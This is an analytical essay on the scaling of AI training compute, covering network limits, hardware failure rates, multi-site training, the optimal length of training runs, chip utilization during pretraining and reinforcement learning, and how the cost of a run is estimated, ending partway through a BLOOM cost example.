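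Faster networks postpone this limit. Each Nvidia GB300 GPU has a connection of 800 gigabits a second beyond its rack, double the GB200's. Public tests still cover only a small part of the range of cluster sizes. The largest Nvidia system in the latest MLPerf benchmark had 10,240 GB300s, and Google's largest had 8,192 TPUs, according to Hardwareluxx. That is about a tenth of the number of chips OpenAI used for Astra.

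### Failures

Those benchmark runs take only minutes, so they are weak evidence of reliability over weeks. The best public record of that reliability is in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, such as those for software updates. Of the 419 unexpected ones, about 78% had confirmed or suspected hardware causes, and problems with GPUs, including their memory, made up 59%.

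These numbers give a rough forecast for a larger run:

54 × 24 hours ÷ 419 interruptions = 3.1 hours between interruptions

3.1 hours × 16,384 chips ≈ 50,700 chip-hours per interruption

50,700 chip-hours ÷ 100,000 chips ≈ 0.5 hours between interruptions

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour, even though a single GPU would run for almost six years before causing an interruption. This assumes that interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips and that newer hardware is as reliable as Meta's H100s, which wasn't true of early GB200 systems.

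The total time lost depends on how much each interruption wastes. Developers regularly save the model's state as a checkpoint, and after a failure they lose the work done since the last checkpoint plus the time it takes to restart. Meta kept more than 90% of its time productive, so it lost at most 130 hours, or an average of at most 17 minutes per interruption. At 100,000 chips, losing 17 minutes every half hour would waste more than half of the run. To keep the loss to 10%, as Meta did, the developer could lose only three minutes per interruption.

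Developers can recover from failures faster by keeping recent checkpoints in the memory of neighboring machines instead of writing them to slower storage, and by keeping spare servers ready to replace broken ones. With data parallelism, they can also drop the copy of the model that contains the fault and let the others continue. OpenAI must have found a workable combination for Astra, but it hasn't published a record of interruptions that would show how much time it lost.

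### Training across several sites

A developer that runs out of room at one site can connect several sites. Data parallelism suits this best because the sites need to exchange corrections only once per round. Bandwidth is a bigger concern than signal delay. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber, which is short compared with a round of several seconds.

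Suppose two sites each hold complete copies of the model and exchange 16-bit corrections. Each must send 2 bytes per parameter every round. A round takes 6 × parameters × tokens in the batch operations, so the number of parameters cancels:

bytes per second = useful FLOP/s ÷ (3 × tokens in the batch)

Meta's 16,384 H100s delivered 6.6 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP/s. Splitting them between two sites would have required a link carrying about 1 terabit a second in each direction, slightly more than the network connection of a single GB300. For 100,000 GB200s at 40% utilization and the same batch size, the requirement rises to 16 terabits a second, which a few fiber pairs could carry. A larger batch would lower the requirement.

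Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth between sites, because the sites exchange corrections for all the parameters while each token uses only a few of them. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's proportions, the requirement is 18 times as high, or about 290 terabits a second. These figures are averages over the whole round, and real links need spare capacity because the corrections aren't ready at a constant rate.

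Google was the first developer known to have trained a frontier model across multiple data centers. Its 2023 technical report on Gemini describes training Gemini Ultra this way, with data parallelism between groups of 4,096 TPUs. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had also pretrained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centers. Neither company gave the distances between the data centers, which could be neighboring buildings. That may be why Epoch AI describes training across separate campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below the frontier.

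Companies are now building training clusters that span longer distances. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin with dedicated fiber so they could work on the same training jobs. Epoch AI's latest estimates for the two sites total about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes similar multi-campus clusters at Google, around Omaha and Columbus. In Epoch AI's June data, three Google sites in the Omaha area had 380,000 H100-equivalents combined, compared with 310,000 at the company's largest single site. No developer has confirmed which recent models, if any, it trained across such distances.

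If the connections are slow, sites can exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of rounds before the sites combine their changes. With 500 rounds between exchanges, the 16 terabits a second would fall to an average of 32 gigabits. But the copies drift apart in the meantime, and nobody has publicly shown that the method works for the largest models. The startup Prime Intellect used DiLoCo in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents, but that run used only about one eight-thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

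## How long training runs last

Training for twice as long on the same cluster doubles the compute that goes into a model. GPT-3 trained for about two weeks in 2020 and GPT-4 for about three months. But a developer that starts later gets better chips and algorithms. Beyond a certain length, usually estimated at somewhat under nine months, the developer would have done better to start the run later.

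### Growth in run length

Published growth rates for training duration range from 1.2x to 1.5x a year:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | since 2010 | 1.2x | – |
| Ten largest at release | since 2018 | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x |
| Five largest language models at release | since 2020 | 1.4x | 1.3x–1.5x |

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper on AI's power needs from a US electricity research institute, puts growth in training duration at 26% a year for notable models and about 50% a year for frontier models. EPRI took both figures from Epoch AI's data, so they aren't independent measurements.

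Notable models probably show the slowest growth because many were small projects that had always been able to run for weeks. In Epoch AI's list of run lengths, a small language model from Johns Hopkins University trained for 21 days in 2010, longer than GPT-3 did ten years later. The largest models had more room to lengthen their runs. The eight models in the list from 2018 and 2019 that used more than 5 × 10²¹ FLOP had a median run of only 18 days. The 1.4x estimate comes from Epoch AI's sample of 38 language models, which starts two years later, after some of the increase had happened. The estimate's interval overlaps the one for the ten largest models, so the difference could also be due to chance.

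The individual runs show something that the growth rates hide:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 32 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
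| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

Run length grew about 1.5x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 3, close to the fitted trends, but all of that growth came before GPT-4. If runs had kept growing 1.4x a year from GPT-4's 95 days, Grok 3's run would have lasted about 180 days. Instead, it was slightly shorter than GPT-4's, though it used 17 times as much compute.

Epoch AI's list has six models above 10²⁵ FLOP (the four most recent in the table, plus Mistral Large and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B), and all six trained for between 89 and 104 days. This is a small sample, and developers of other large models haven't disclosed how long they trained, but the evidence that the largest training runs have become longer since early 2023 is weak.

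Some smaller models trained for longer, which seems to have made up for their small clusters. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi spent 180 days training Falcon-180B, which came out six months after GPT-4 and used less than a fifth of its compute. Dividing compute by training time shows that GPT-4's cluster did about ten times as many useful operations per second as Falcon-180B's. LG's EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025, trained for 133 days and used less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute.

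### What counts as one run

Even for a single phase of training, outsiders often don't know the dates. Epoch AI lists 90 days for Grok 3, while EPRI thinks it may have taken around 120. EPRI counts from early September, when xAI's cluster was online, to early January, when pretraining ended, but xAI may have started the final run later.

Reinforcement learning makes the length of a training run harder to define. Suppose a developer pretrains a model for 90 days, gives it 30 days of reinforcement learning and releases it. The developer then continues the reinforcement learning for another 60 days and releases the result as a new model. The second model's training could be counted as 180 days in total, 90 days of pretraining or 60 days since the previous release.

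The relevant duration for explaining training compute is 180 days, because training compute is usually defined as all the operations that went into the final version of the model. Time spent on testing between phases doesn't count.

Epoch AI's published trends leave out models that developers fine-tuned from earlier ones, so the second release in the example would probably be missing from the data. The plateau at around 90 to 100 days may therefore be partly a plateau in pretraining, while total training time is still rising. Reinforcement learning can take a long time. OpenAI Five, which used it to learn the video game Dota 2, trained for 296 days before its publication in 2019.

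### The longest worthwhile run

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when a developer should start. In their model, the developer has a fixed budget and must finish by a deadline *T*. It buys its chips at time *S* and trains on them until the deadline. If the performance a dollar buys grows at a constant rate *g*, the compute per dollar is proportional to

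e^(gS) × (T − S)

The first factor is the quality of the chips, which improves the longer the developer waits. The second is the time left to use them. To find the best starting time, we differentiate with respect to *S* and set the result to zero:

e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0

T − S = 1/g

The best length for a training run depends only on how fast chips improve, not on the budget, the deadline or the quality of today's chips.

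Here *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiplier. Sevilla and colleagues used the estimate that performance per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, which makes *g* 0.28 and the best run 3.6 years long. With a deadline six years away, a developer that starts immediately gets 6 units of compute. One that waits almost two and a half years gets chips twice as good and uses them for 3.55 years, for about 7.1 units. One that waits five years gets chips four times as good but has only a year to use them, for 4.1 units.

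Better chips aren't the only benefit of waiting. Algorithms also improve, so a later run can reach the same capability with less compute, and a developer may have a bigger budget next year. If the developer has to commit to all three at the start, their growth rates add:

| What improves while the developer waits | Combined rate *g* | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
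| Chips and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

For algorithmic progress, Sevilla and colleagues used a figure from computer vision, where efficiency improved 44-fold over seven years, or 1.7x a year. They named this figure as the biggest uncertainty in their model.

### Adding chips during a run

A developer can add chips partway through a training run by saving the state of the model, connecting the new chips and continuing. Money that arrives later can still buy chips for the run, so the developer loses nothing by starting before it has the money. If algorithms don't improve, this completely cancels the effect of rising budgets, and the best length for a run goes back to 3.6 years.

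Algorithms are different because the developer may have to fix the training recipe at the start. An early start then commits all the chips it adds later to an old recipe. In exchange, it gains only some extra months on what was still a small cluster. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026. If *h*, *a* and *b* are the growth rates of hardware, algorithms and budgets, the best length *L* satisfies

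(1 + a/(b + h)) × hL + ab/(b + h)² × (e^((b + h)L) − 1) = 1

*L* has no simple formula, but solving the equation numerically with the 2022 growth rates gives 10.2 months. This is between the 6.5 months for a developer that can't add chips and the 1.2 years for one whose budget doesn't grow.

### The 2025 update

Epoch AI's 2025 update uses newer rates of 1.35x a year for hardware and 3x for algorithms:

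ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40

12 months ÷ 1.40 = 8.6 months

The 90% interval for the limit on run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI estimated that run length would reach this limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. That estimate uses the fitted trend, and the recent plateau suggests a later date. If run length grew 1.4x a year from Grok 3's 90 days, it would reach 8.6 months in spring 2028.

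The update leaves out rising budgets on the grounds that developers can probably add new chips during a run. The 2026 equation shows that leaving them out isn't quite right when algorithms are also improving. With the 2025 rates and spending growth of 2.4x a year, it gives a run length of about 6.9 months instead of 8.6.

### The cost of missing the best length

The limit isn't a sharp one. In the simple model, a run *k* times as long as the best one gets k × e^(1 − k) of the best result. The result here is effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. For the 8.6-month estimate:

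| Run length | Relative to the best length | Share of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | one quarter | 53% |
| 4.3 months | half | 82% |
| 8.6 months | equal | 100% |
| 12.9 months | one and a half times | 91% |
| 17.2 months | twice | 74% |
| 25.7 months | three times | 41% |

A developer that trains for twice the optimal length ends up with only about a quarter less compute than it could have had, and frontier compute grows by more than that in three months. A run of a year or more could therefore be reasonable, particularly if the developer had trouble getting more chips.

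The same flatness makes short runs attractive. Training for 4.3 months achieves 82% of the best result and leaves the developer more than four months to use the chips for something else. Even a 90-day run achieves about 66%.

### Objections to the model

One objection is that chips don't improve smoothly. If a major design comes out every two and a half years, only about one three-month period in ten contains a release. In the other nine, a developer that delays a three-month run gets no better chips. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that chips improve in steps, but expected this to change the best run length by only a few months.

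In Epoch AI's data, chip price-performance was flat for a period before mid-2024 and then doubled, which allows a rough check of how much uneven hardware progress changes the limit on training run length. While price-performance is flat, the only gain from waiting to start a run comes from better algorithms, and the limit rises from 8.6 to 10.9 months. If the doubling took a year, the limit during that year would have been 6.7 months. Uneven hardware progress therefore affects the limit, but less than the uncertainty about algorithmic progress does.

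A more serious problem is that the model counts the full price of the chips as a cost of one run, even though the developer goes on to use them for the next AI model, for experiments or for serving users. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of research and development compute at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

If chips have other uses, the cost of a run depends on its chip-hours. Using 200,000 chips for 45 days then costs about the same as using 100,000 for 90, and the shorter run can start 45 days later with a better algorithm and still finish at the same time. At the extreme, this favors waiting until the last moment and using an enormous number of chips very briefly. Sevilla and colleagues recognized this incentive for developers that rent their hardware and said their model doesn't apply to those developers.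 In practice, developers have a limited number of chips, and splitting a batch among more of them eventually stops making training faster. A run may therefore last three months mainly because the planned training takes that long on the available cluster.

This objection undermines the model as an explanation of what developers do, but it weakens the case for the upper limit less, because it is another reason for developers to keep runs short.

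The spring 2023 analysis that found many runs using outdated GPUs also tested the model. Longer runs generally didn't have worse chips than shorter runs from the same year, as they should have if developers were trading run length against better hardware. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that progress in chips and algorithms was too unpredictable to plan around. The analysis concluded with more than 95% confidence that the model didn't describe how developers had chosen run lengths. But the longest run in the data lasted six months, which contradicted only the strictest version of the limit.

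Jaime Sevilla, the lead author of the original model, later agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of about a year on training runs to roughly hold as long as chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

That reading seems fair, but the data can't confirm it. Three-month runs are consistent with a limit of nine months, a limit of two years, or no economic limit. OpenAI Five's training lasted longer than 8.6 months, but it is a single case and still within Epoch AI's interval.

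### The disputed rate of algorithmic progress

The limit depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that rate differ by an order of magnitude across sources (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). The table combines several possible rates with hardware progress of 1.35x a year. The last column assumes run length grows 1.4x a year from Grok 3's 90 days.

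| Algorithmic progress per year | Longest worthwhile run | When runs would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 21 months | start of 2031 |
| 2x | 12 months | spring 2029 |
| 3x | 8.6 months | spring 2028 |
| 6x | 5.7 months | early 2027 |
| 10x | 4.6 months | mid-2026 |
| 50x | 2.8 months | already passed |

Published estimates support every row. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x, citing a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6x, with a range of 1x to 50x, and about 9x for the models with the best algorithms at each point in time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and gives a best guess of 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. At 10x, the limit is only about one and a half times the length of Grok 3's run.

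The highest estimates matter less here because they measure progress in catching up to existing models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls 16x to 60x a year. A comment on it objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people consider inefficient for their size. A follower can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which greatly reduces the compute needed to catch up with that model but doesn't help a developer trying to surpass every existing one.

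The lowest estimate covers only the core training algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that, apart from the well-tuned Transformer, core improvements since 2018 add up to less than 10x, or about 30% a year. Its author claims no expertise, but the argument rests partly on experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). That study attributes 72% of measured efficiency gains, in log terms, to the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer. Most of the rest came from correcting the balance between model size and training data. Both gains grow with compute.

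Such gains can look like steady progress even if nobody invents anything. A developer that moves from a small Transformer to a large one gains a bigger advantage over the design Transformers replaced, and this appears in a trend line as algorithmic improvement. But the developer already has the Transformer, so delaying its next run by six months wouldn't produce the same gain again. Only improvements that don't yet exist when a run starts should count in working out its best length.

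Even some of those improvements don't require waiting. A developer can switch to better training data halfway through a run, or apply a new reinforcement learning method after pretraining. The model should use only the rate of improvements that arrive later and can't be added to a run in progress. Nobody seems to have measured that rate. It is probably well below the 10x best guess, which includes post-training and improvements in data. If it is as low as 1.3x, runs could grow to nearly two years before waiting became the better choice. The *Origin* experiments were small, though, and estimating frontier-scale gains from them requires extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. I would treat 8.6 months as a reasonable middle value between about five months and almost two years, which makes any specific date for reaching the limit very uncertain.

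### Pressure to release

Competition may stop runs from getting longer well before they reach any of these limits. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of language model performance, for about a year. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change hands about five times during an 8.6-month run.

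Frequent releases don't prove that training runs are getting shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 about two months apart. Those gaps are shorter than any of the six largest runs with known lengths, so OpenAI must have trained models in parallel, built on earlier ones or used shorter runs. A company can also keep one long run going while it releases improved versions of its current model.

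The lengths of the newest runs would help settle this, but developers haven't published them, and Epoch AI's list ends in July 2025. EPRI expects pressure to release models to slow the growth in run length, and assumes 10 to 20% a year. At that rate, runs would grow from 100 days in 2025 to between 160 and 250 days in 2030. That whole range is longer than the 4.6 months implied by algorithmic progress of 10x a year, and its upper end is just short of the 8.6-month limit.

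## How much of the chips' capacity is used

Utilization has grown the least of the physical factors. OpenAI got about 20% of its chips' peak performance when it trained GPT-3 in 2020, and Google got 46% with PaLM two years later. Most figures published since then are between 20% and 50%, and one of the newest is near the bottom of that range. Sparse models and reinforcement learning are both lowering utilization.

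### Calculating utilization

Since training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter (one that the token passes through), utilization is

6 × active parameters × tokens ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds)

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives all the inputs for Beam, an open-weight model with 23.4 billion active parameters. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days, and takes each chip's 16-bit peak as 2,250 trillion FLOP/s:

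work done: 6 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 23.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

capacity: 6,144 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 1.89 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

utilization: about 13%

Reflection reports 21%, which is the rate while the cluster was running at full speed. The cluster sped up slowly after every restart, and including those periods lowers the average to 18%. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into work that ended up in the model, a share engineers call goodput. The rest went to failures, lost progress and 1.7 days of other uses. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 14%, close to the direct calculation.

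The physical identity includes all the time from start to end, so the lowest of these utilization figures is the correct one to use in it. Combining the 21% figure with the full 21.9 days would overstate Beam's training compute by 64%.

Hardware FLOP utilization counts every operation the chips perform, including work they repeat to save memory. For PaLM it was 57.8%, compared with 46.2% when only the model's own arithmetic is counted, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026). The chips therefore did 25% more operations than the model needed. Google's PaLM team proposed the stricter measure, which leaves out repeated work, as a replacement, according to *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that the "GPU utilization" shown in monitoring software, a separate measure, can stay high while a chip is mostly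 waiting for memory.

The six-operation rule leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. That work was only about 2% of the total in Beam's pretraining, but it grows with the length of the text. Some papers, such as *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), add a term for it. Reflection didn't, and its reported utilization fell to 7.7% when it trained Beam on sequences of 512,000 tokens. Part of that drop probably comes from attention work that the rule doesn't count.

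### Where the rest goes

Even one large matrix multiplication usually falls short of the chip's peak rate. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites a best achievable rate on an H100 of about 795 trillion FLOP/s, or 80% of the 989 trillion peak. *LLMQ* (2025) reports 75% for Nvidia's L40S, but 103% and 108% for two gaming cards, so a maker's specification isn't always an upper limit.

Chips wait for memory mainly during the small steps between multiplications. Engineers can fuse several of these steps into one program, which keeps intermediate results on the chip instead of writing them to memory and reading them back. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports that fusion raised throughput by 19% for a model the size of GPT-3.

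Exchanges between chips can leave far more of their capacity unused. In DeepSeek-V3, sending tokens to experts and back can take up to 60% of training time without optimization, according to Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Developers keep the heaviest traffic inside a rack and try to do arithmetic during the exchanges. This overlap may help little, because communication and arithmetic compete for the same parts of the chip. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, split each batch in two so that one half could compute while the other communicated. Hiding all the communication without slowing either process would have raised throughput by up to 17%. In practice, the exchanges took twice as long, the multiplications took 20% longer, and throughput rose 1%.

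Pipeline gaps shrink if each group of chips holds several short stretches of layers instead of one long one, because the first examples then reach the last group sooner. With four groups and a batch split into 12 portions, giving each group four stretches would cut the idle time from 20% to about 6%, but the groups would have to exchange data more often.

Developers sometimes use recomputation, which saves memory but lowers throughput. Chips normally store intermediate results until they work out the corrections, but they can discard the results and calculate them again. When Tao and colleagues did this for every layer, peak memory use fell by 25% and throughput by 21%. Moving the results to the server's main memory wasn't a good alternative, since a GPU produced them at 384 gigabytes a second and its link to that memory could carry only 63. Developers can instead recompute only selected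 steps or store some results in 8 bits. Reflection pretrained Beam without any recomputation.

GPUs can also sit idle because the server's CPU is too slow to start the next small program. To reduce this delay, engineers can record a sequence of programs once and replay it. Nvidia got a speedup of about 10% on DeepSeek-V3 this way, but it used roughly 7 gigabytes of extra memory.

Reflection lost about an hour to a typical restart. It took about 10 minutes to resume training and another 34 to get back to 90% of full speed. For the last fifth of the run, engineers adjusted the alerts and the checkpoint schedule and improved fault detection, and goodput rose from 73% to 92%.

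### Reported values since 2020

Each figure in the table is useful arithmetic as a share of the chips' 16-bit peak. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, and *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) gives the chip time as 405 years on one V100. The GPT-3 figure is that compute divided by what one V100 could do at peak speed in that time. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 figures are Nvidia's benchmark speeds divided by the chips' peaks.

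| Model or test | Year | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10,000 V100s | 20% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46% |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 2,048 A100s | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| *Deep Ignorance* models | 2025 | 128 H100s | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B, benchmark | 2026 | 256 H100s | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 2026 | 256 GB200s | 34% |
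| Olmo-core, 16-bit tests | 2026 | 16 to 512 B300s | 34–40% |
| Beam, at full speed | 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 21% |

The highest figure comes from one of the smallest clusters. The benchmarks also somewhat overstate throughput, because they assign tokens to a model's experts evenly or at random. When Tao and colleagues used the models' own assignments instead, throughput was 1% lower in one test and 9% lower in another.

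Epoch AI estimates that utilization rises 1.1x a year, but it left this estimate out of its main breakdown because both the trend and the sample of 22 models were so small. Utilization's estimated share of compute growth is 7%, with an interval of 0% to 12%. Leaving the estimate out was sensible, partly because a steady yearly rate doesn't fit the runs in the table well. Utilization rose 2.3-fold in the two years from GPT-3 to PaLM, which would have taken almost nine years at 1.1x a year, and the large runs listed since then have been only slightly better than PaLM, or worse.

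### The choice of peak

A developer that switches to a shorter number format can train faster and still report lower utilization. Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3 on the same number of GB200s in both BF16 and FP8:

| Format | Useful FLOP/s per GPU | Against BF16 peak | Against FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 857 trillion | 34% | – |
| FP8 | 1,048 trillion | 42% | 21% |

Training was 22% faster in FP8 than in BF16. Utilization rose from 34% to 42% when measured against the BF16 peak, but fell from 34% to 21% when measured against the peak of the format in use, because FP8 doubled the peak speed without doubling the useful speed.

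Researchers differ on which peak to divide by when they calculate utilization. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) always uses the BF16 peak, while *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy* uses the peak of the format in which the run was trained. Either works in the physical identity if the chip-performance factor uses the same peak. But if an analyst assumes BF16 for a run that used FP8, the gain from the format will show up as higher utilization, which can even exceed 100%. For example, a run that reached 25% of Rubin's FP8 peak would reach 109% of its BF16 peak.

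Even the peak for a single format can vary. Reflection's figure of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s is the specification for one version of the B300. Others give 2,500 trillion for the GB300, and Beam's utilization would be 19% instead of 21% if calculated with that peak.

### Larger clusters and sparse models

The drop in utilization from 43% to 38% in the table is only partly because Meta doubled its cluster for Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 38% stage also used sequences 16 times as long.

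Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently because they do little arithmetic for each parameter they store and divide it into many small multiplications. Nvidia found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for Llama 3.1 405B, which isn't a mixture-of-experts model, but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Utilization in the Qwen3 benchmark was only 32% on 256 H100s, while Meta had reached 43% on 8,192.

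Developers accept lower utilization with sparse models because these models need less compute for the same quality. According to Nvidia's Megatron Core report, recent sparse models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable dense models. Lower utilization therefore doesn't necessarily mean a developer gets less for its money.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lowers utilization because the model has to generate answers, which leaves much of the chips' capacity unused. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's parameters from memory but do only about two operations with each parameter. Generating many texts at once raises utilization because the chips can use each parameter they read for all the texts. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) measured 46 to 47% utilization for PaLM on 64 TPU v4s when reading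 prompts. When generating text, utilization ranged from 11% with 64 texts at once to 37% with 512.

A training batch may start out large, but it shrinks as the shorter answers finish. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on eight Nvidia A40 GPUs with 128 answers per batch (*Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*). Each GPU's speed fell from 13.7 trillion FLOP/s at the start of generation to 0.11 trillion near the end, or from 9% to less than 0.1% of the A40's 16-bit peak of about 150 trillion. Depending on the maximum answer length, the GPUs were working on a single remaining answer for 46 to 82% of generation time.

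Generation made up 50 to 55% of each training step in *TAILROLL* (2026), about 70% in *RollPacker* (2025), and 84 to 91% in *History Rhymes* (2025), which allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens.

These shares give a rough estimate of utilization for the whole process. If the developer trains once on every generated token, generation takes two operations per parameter for each token and training takes six, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic. If it also takes 70% of the time, the chips work a seventh as fast during generation as during training. With 40% utilization during training, utilization over the whole step would average 16%.

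Developers can reduce the waiting by having separate groups of GPUs generate answers and train the model at the same time. Reflection did this for Beam, with about four to five GPUs generating answers for each one that trained. But some answers then come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which Zhao and colleagues warn may affect accuracy.

In one setup in *TIDE* (2026), waiting for long answers wasted only 8.4% of all GPU-hours. That figure compares generation speed with the fastest possible on the same chips, so it excludes the inefficiency of writing one token at a time.

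Published utilization figures for reinforcement learning often leave out generation. The figure in *ThunderSync* (2026) excludes the GPUs used for generation and the arithmetic they perform. According to *Planner-R1* (2025), the figure from verl, a widely used training software package, covers only the model updates. Neither figure is suitable for calculating total training compute.

Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam, or about 294,000 chip-days, compared with 135,000 for pretraining. When reinforcement learning takes up this much of the chip time, average utilization over all of a model's training could fall even if pretraining became more efficient.

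### The ceiling

A developer at 40% utilization could get at most 2.5x as much compute from the same chips by reaching 100%, or 2x by reaching the 80% that a large matrix multiplication achieves on an H100. When training compute grows 5x a year, a one-time gain of 2.5x equals less than seven months of growth. A fall from 40% to the 16% in the reinforcement learning example would cut compute by the same factor of 2.5.

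## Spending on training runs

Developers can buy better chips, more chips and more time on them, but they can't directly buy higher utilization. The cost of a frontier training run grew about 2.4x a year from 2016 to 2023, counting only the computing used in the final run. AI companies' total compute bills have recently grown faster, and much of that money goes to experiments and to serving users.

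### How to price a run

Cottier and colleagues chose their 41 models from the 796 notable models in Epoch AI's database. They kept the 276 that had compute estimates and fell within the study's period, then narrowed these to the ones that ranked among the ten largest at release. They also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices, covering 24 kinds of chip in all.

Their preferred measure is amortized cost, which charges a run for the value its chips lose while it lasts. A chip loses value mainly because better ones come out, so they assumed that its value falls as fast as price-performance improves, by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip is then worth 72% of its purchase price after one year. The formula is

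hardware cost = value per chip at the start × chip-years used × 0.322

where 0.322 is 0.14 × ln 10, the same rate expressed as a continuous yearly loss. They then added electricity, based on the chips' rated power, the share of it that chips draw in practice (75% for GPUs and 43% for TPUs), and the extra power for cooling.

The cloud measure multiplies chip-hours by a rental price. Cottier and colleagues usually used the price for a three-year commitment, because quotes they requested suggested that large customers pay about that much even for shorter commitments. On average, cloud costs were about twice as high as amortized costs. A cloud provider also has to cover buildings, staff and idle chips, and make a profit.

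Acquisition cost is the full price of the chips, servers and network, however long the run uses them.

| Measure | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4x | 2.0x–2.9x |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5x | 2.1x–3.1x |
| Acquisition | 40 | 2.5x | 2.1x–3.0x |

The growth rates are more reliable than the cost estimate for any one model. When Cottier and colleagues varied the depreciation rate between 0.10 and 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, costs moved by 10 to 15% on average and the growth rate hardly changed. But they estimate that the amortized cost of a single model could be off by a factor of three or four if it was trained on GPUs, and by a factor of five if it was trained on TPUs. For example, they estimate that a TPU v4 cost Google about $2,200 to make and that a comparable GPU would have sold for $12,100, so they used a figure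 in between, about $5,200.

### One run at three prices

BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model released in 2022 by the BigScience research collaboration, is a good example because its developers disclosed so much. According to Cottier and colleagues, the developers used 384 A100s for 126 days, a total of 1,161,261 chip-hours (132.6 chip-years).

An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies that by 1.66, and the network between servers by another 1.23:

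$15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600 per chip

$30,600 × 384 ≈ $11.8 million acquisition cost

By the study's dating rules, the chips had been available for about 1.7 years when training began, so they had kept 58% of their value, or $17,700 each:

$17,700 × 132.6 × 0.322 ≈ $0.76 million

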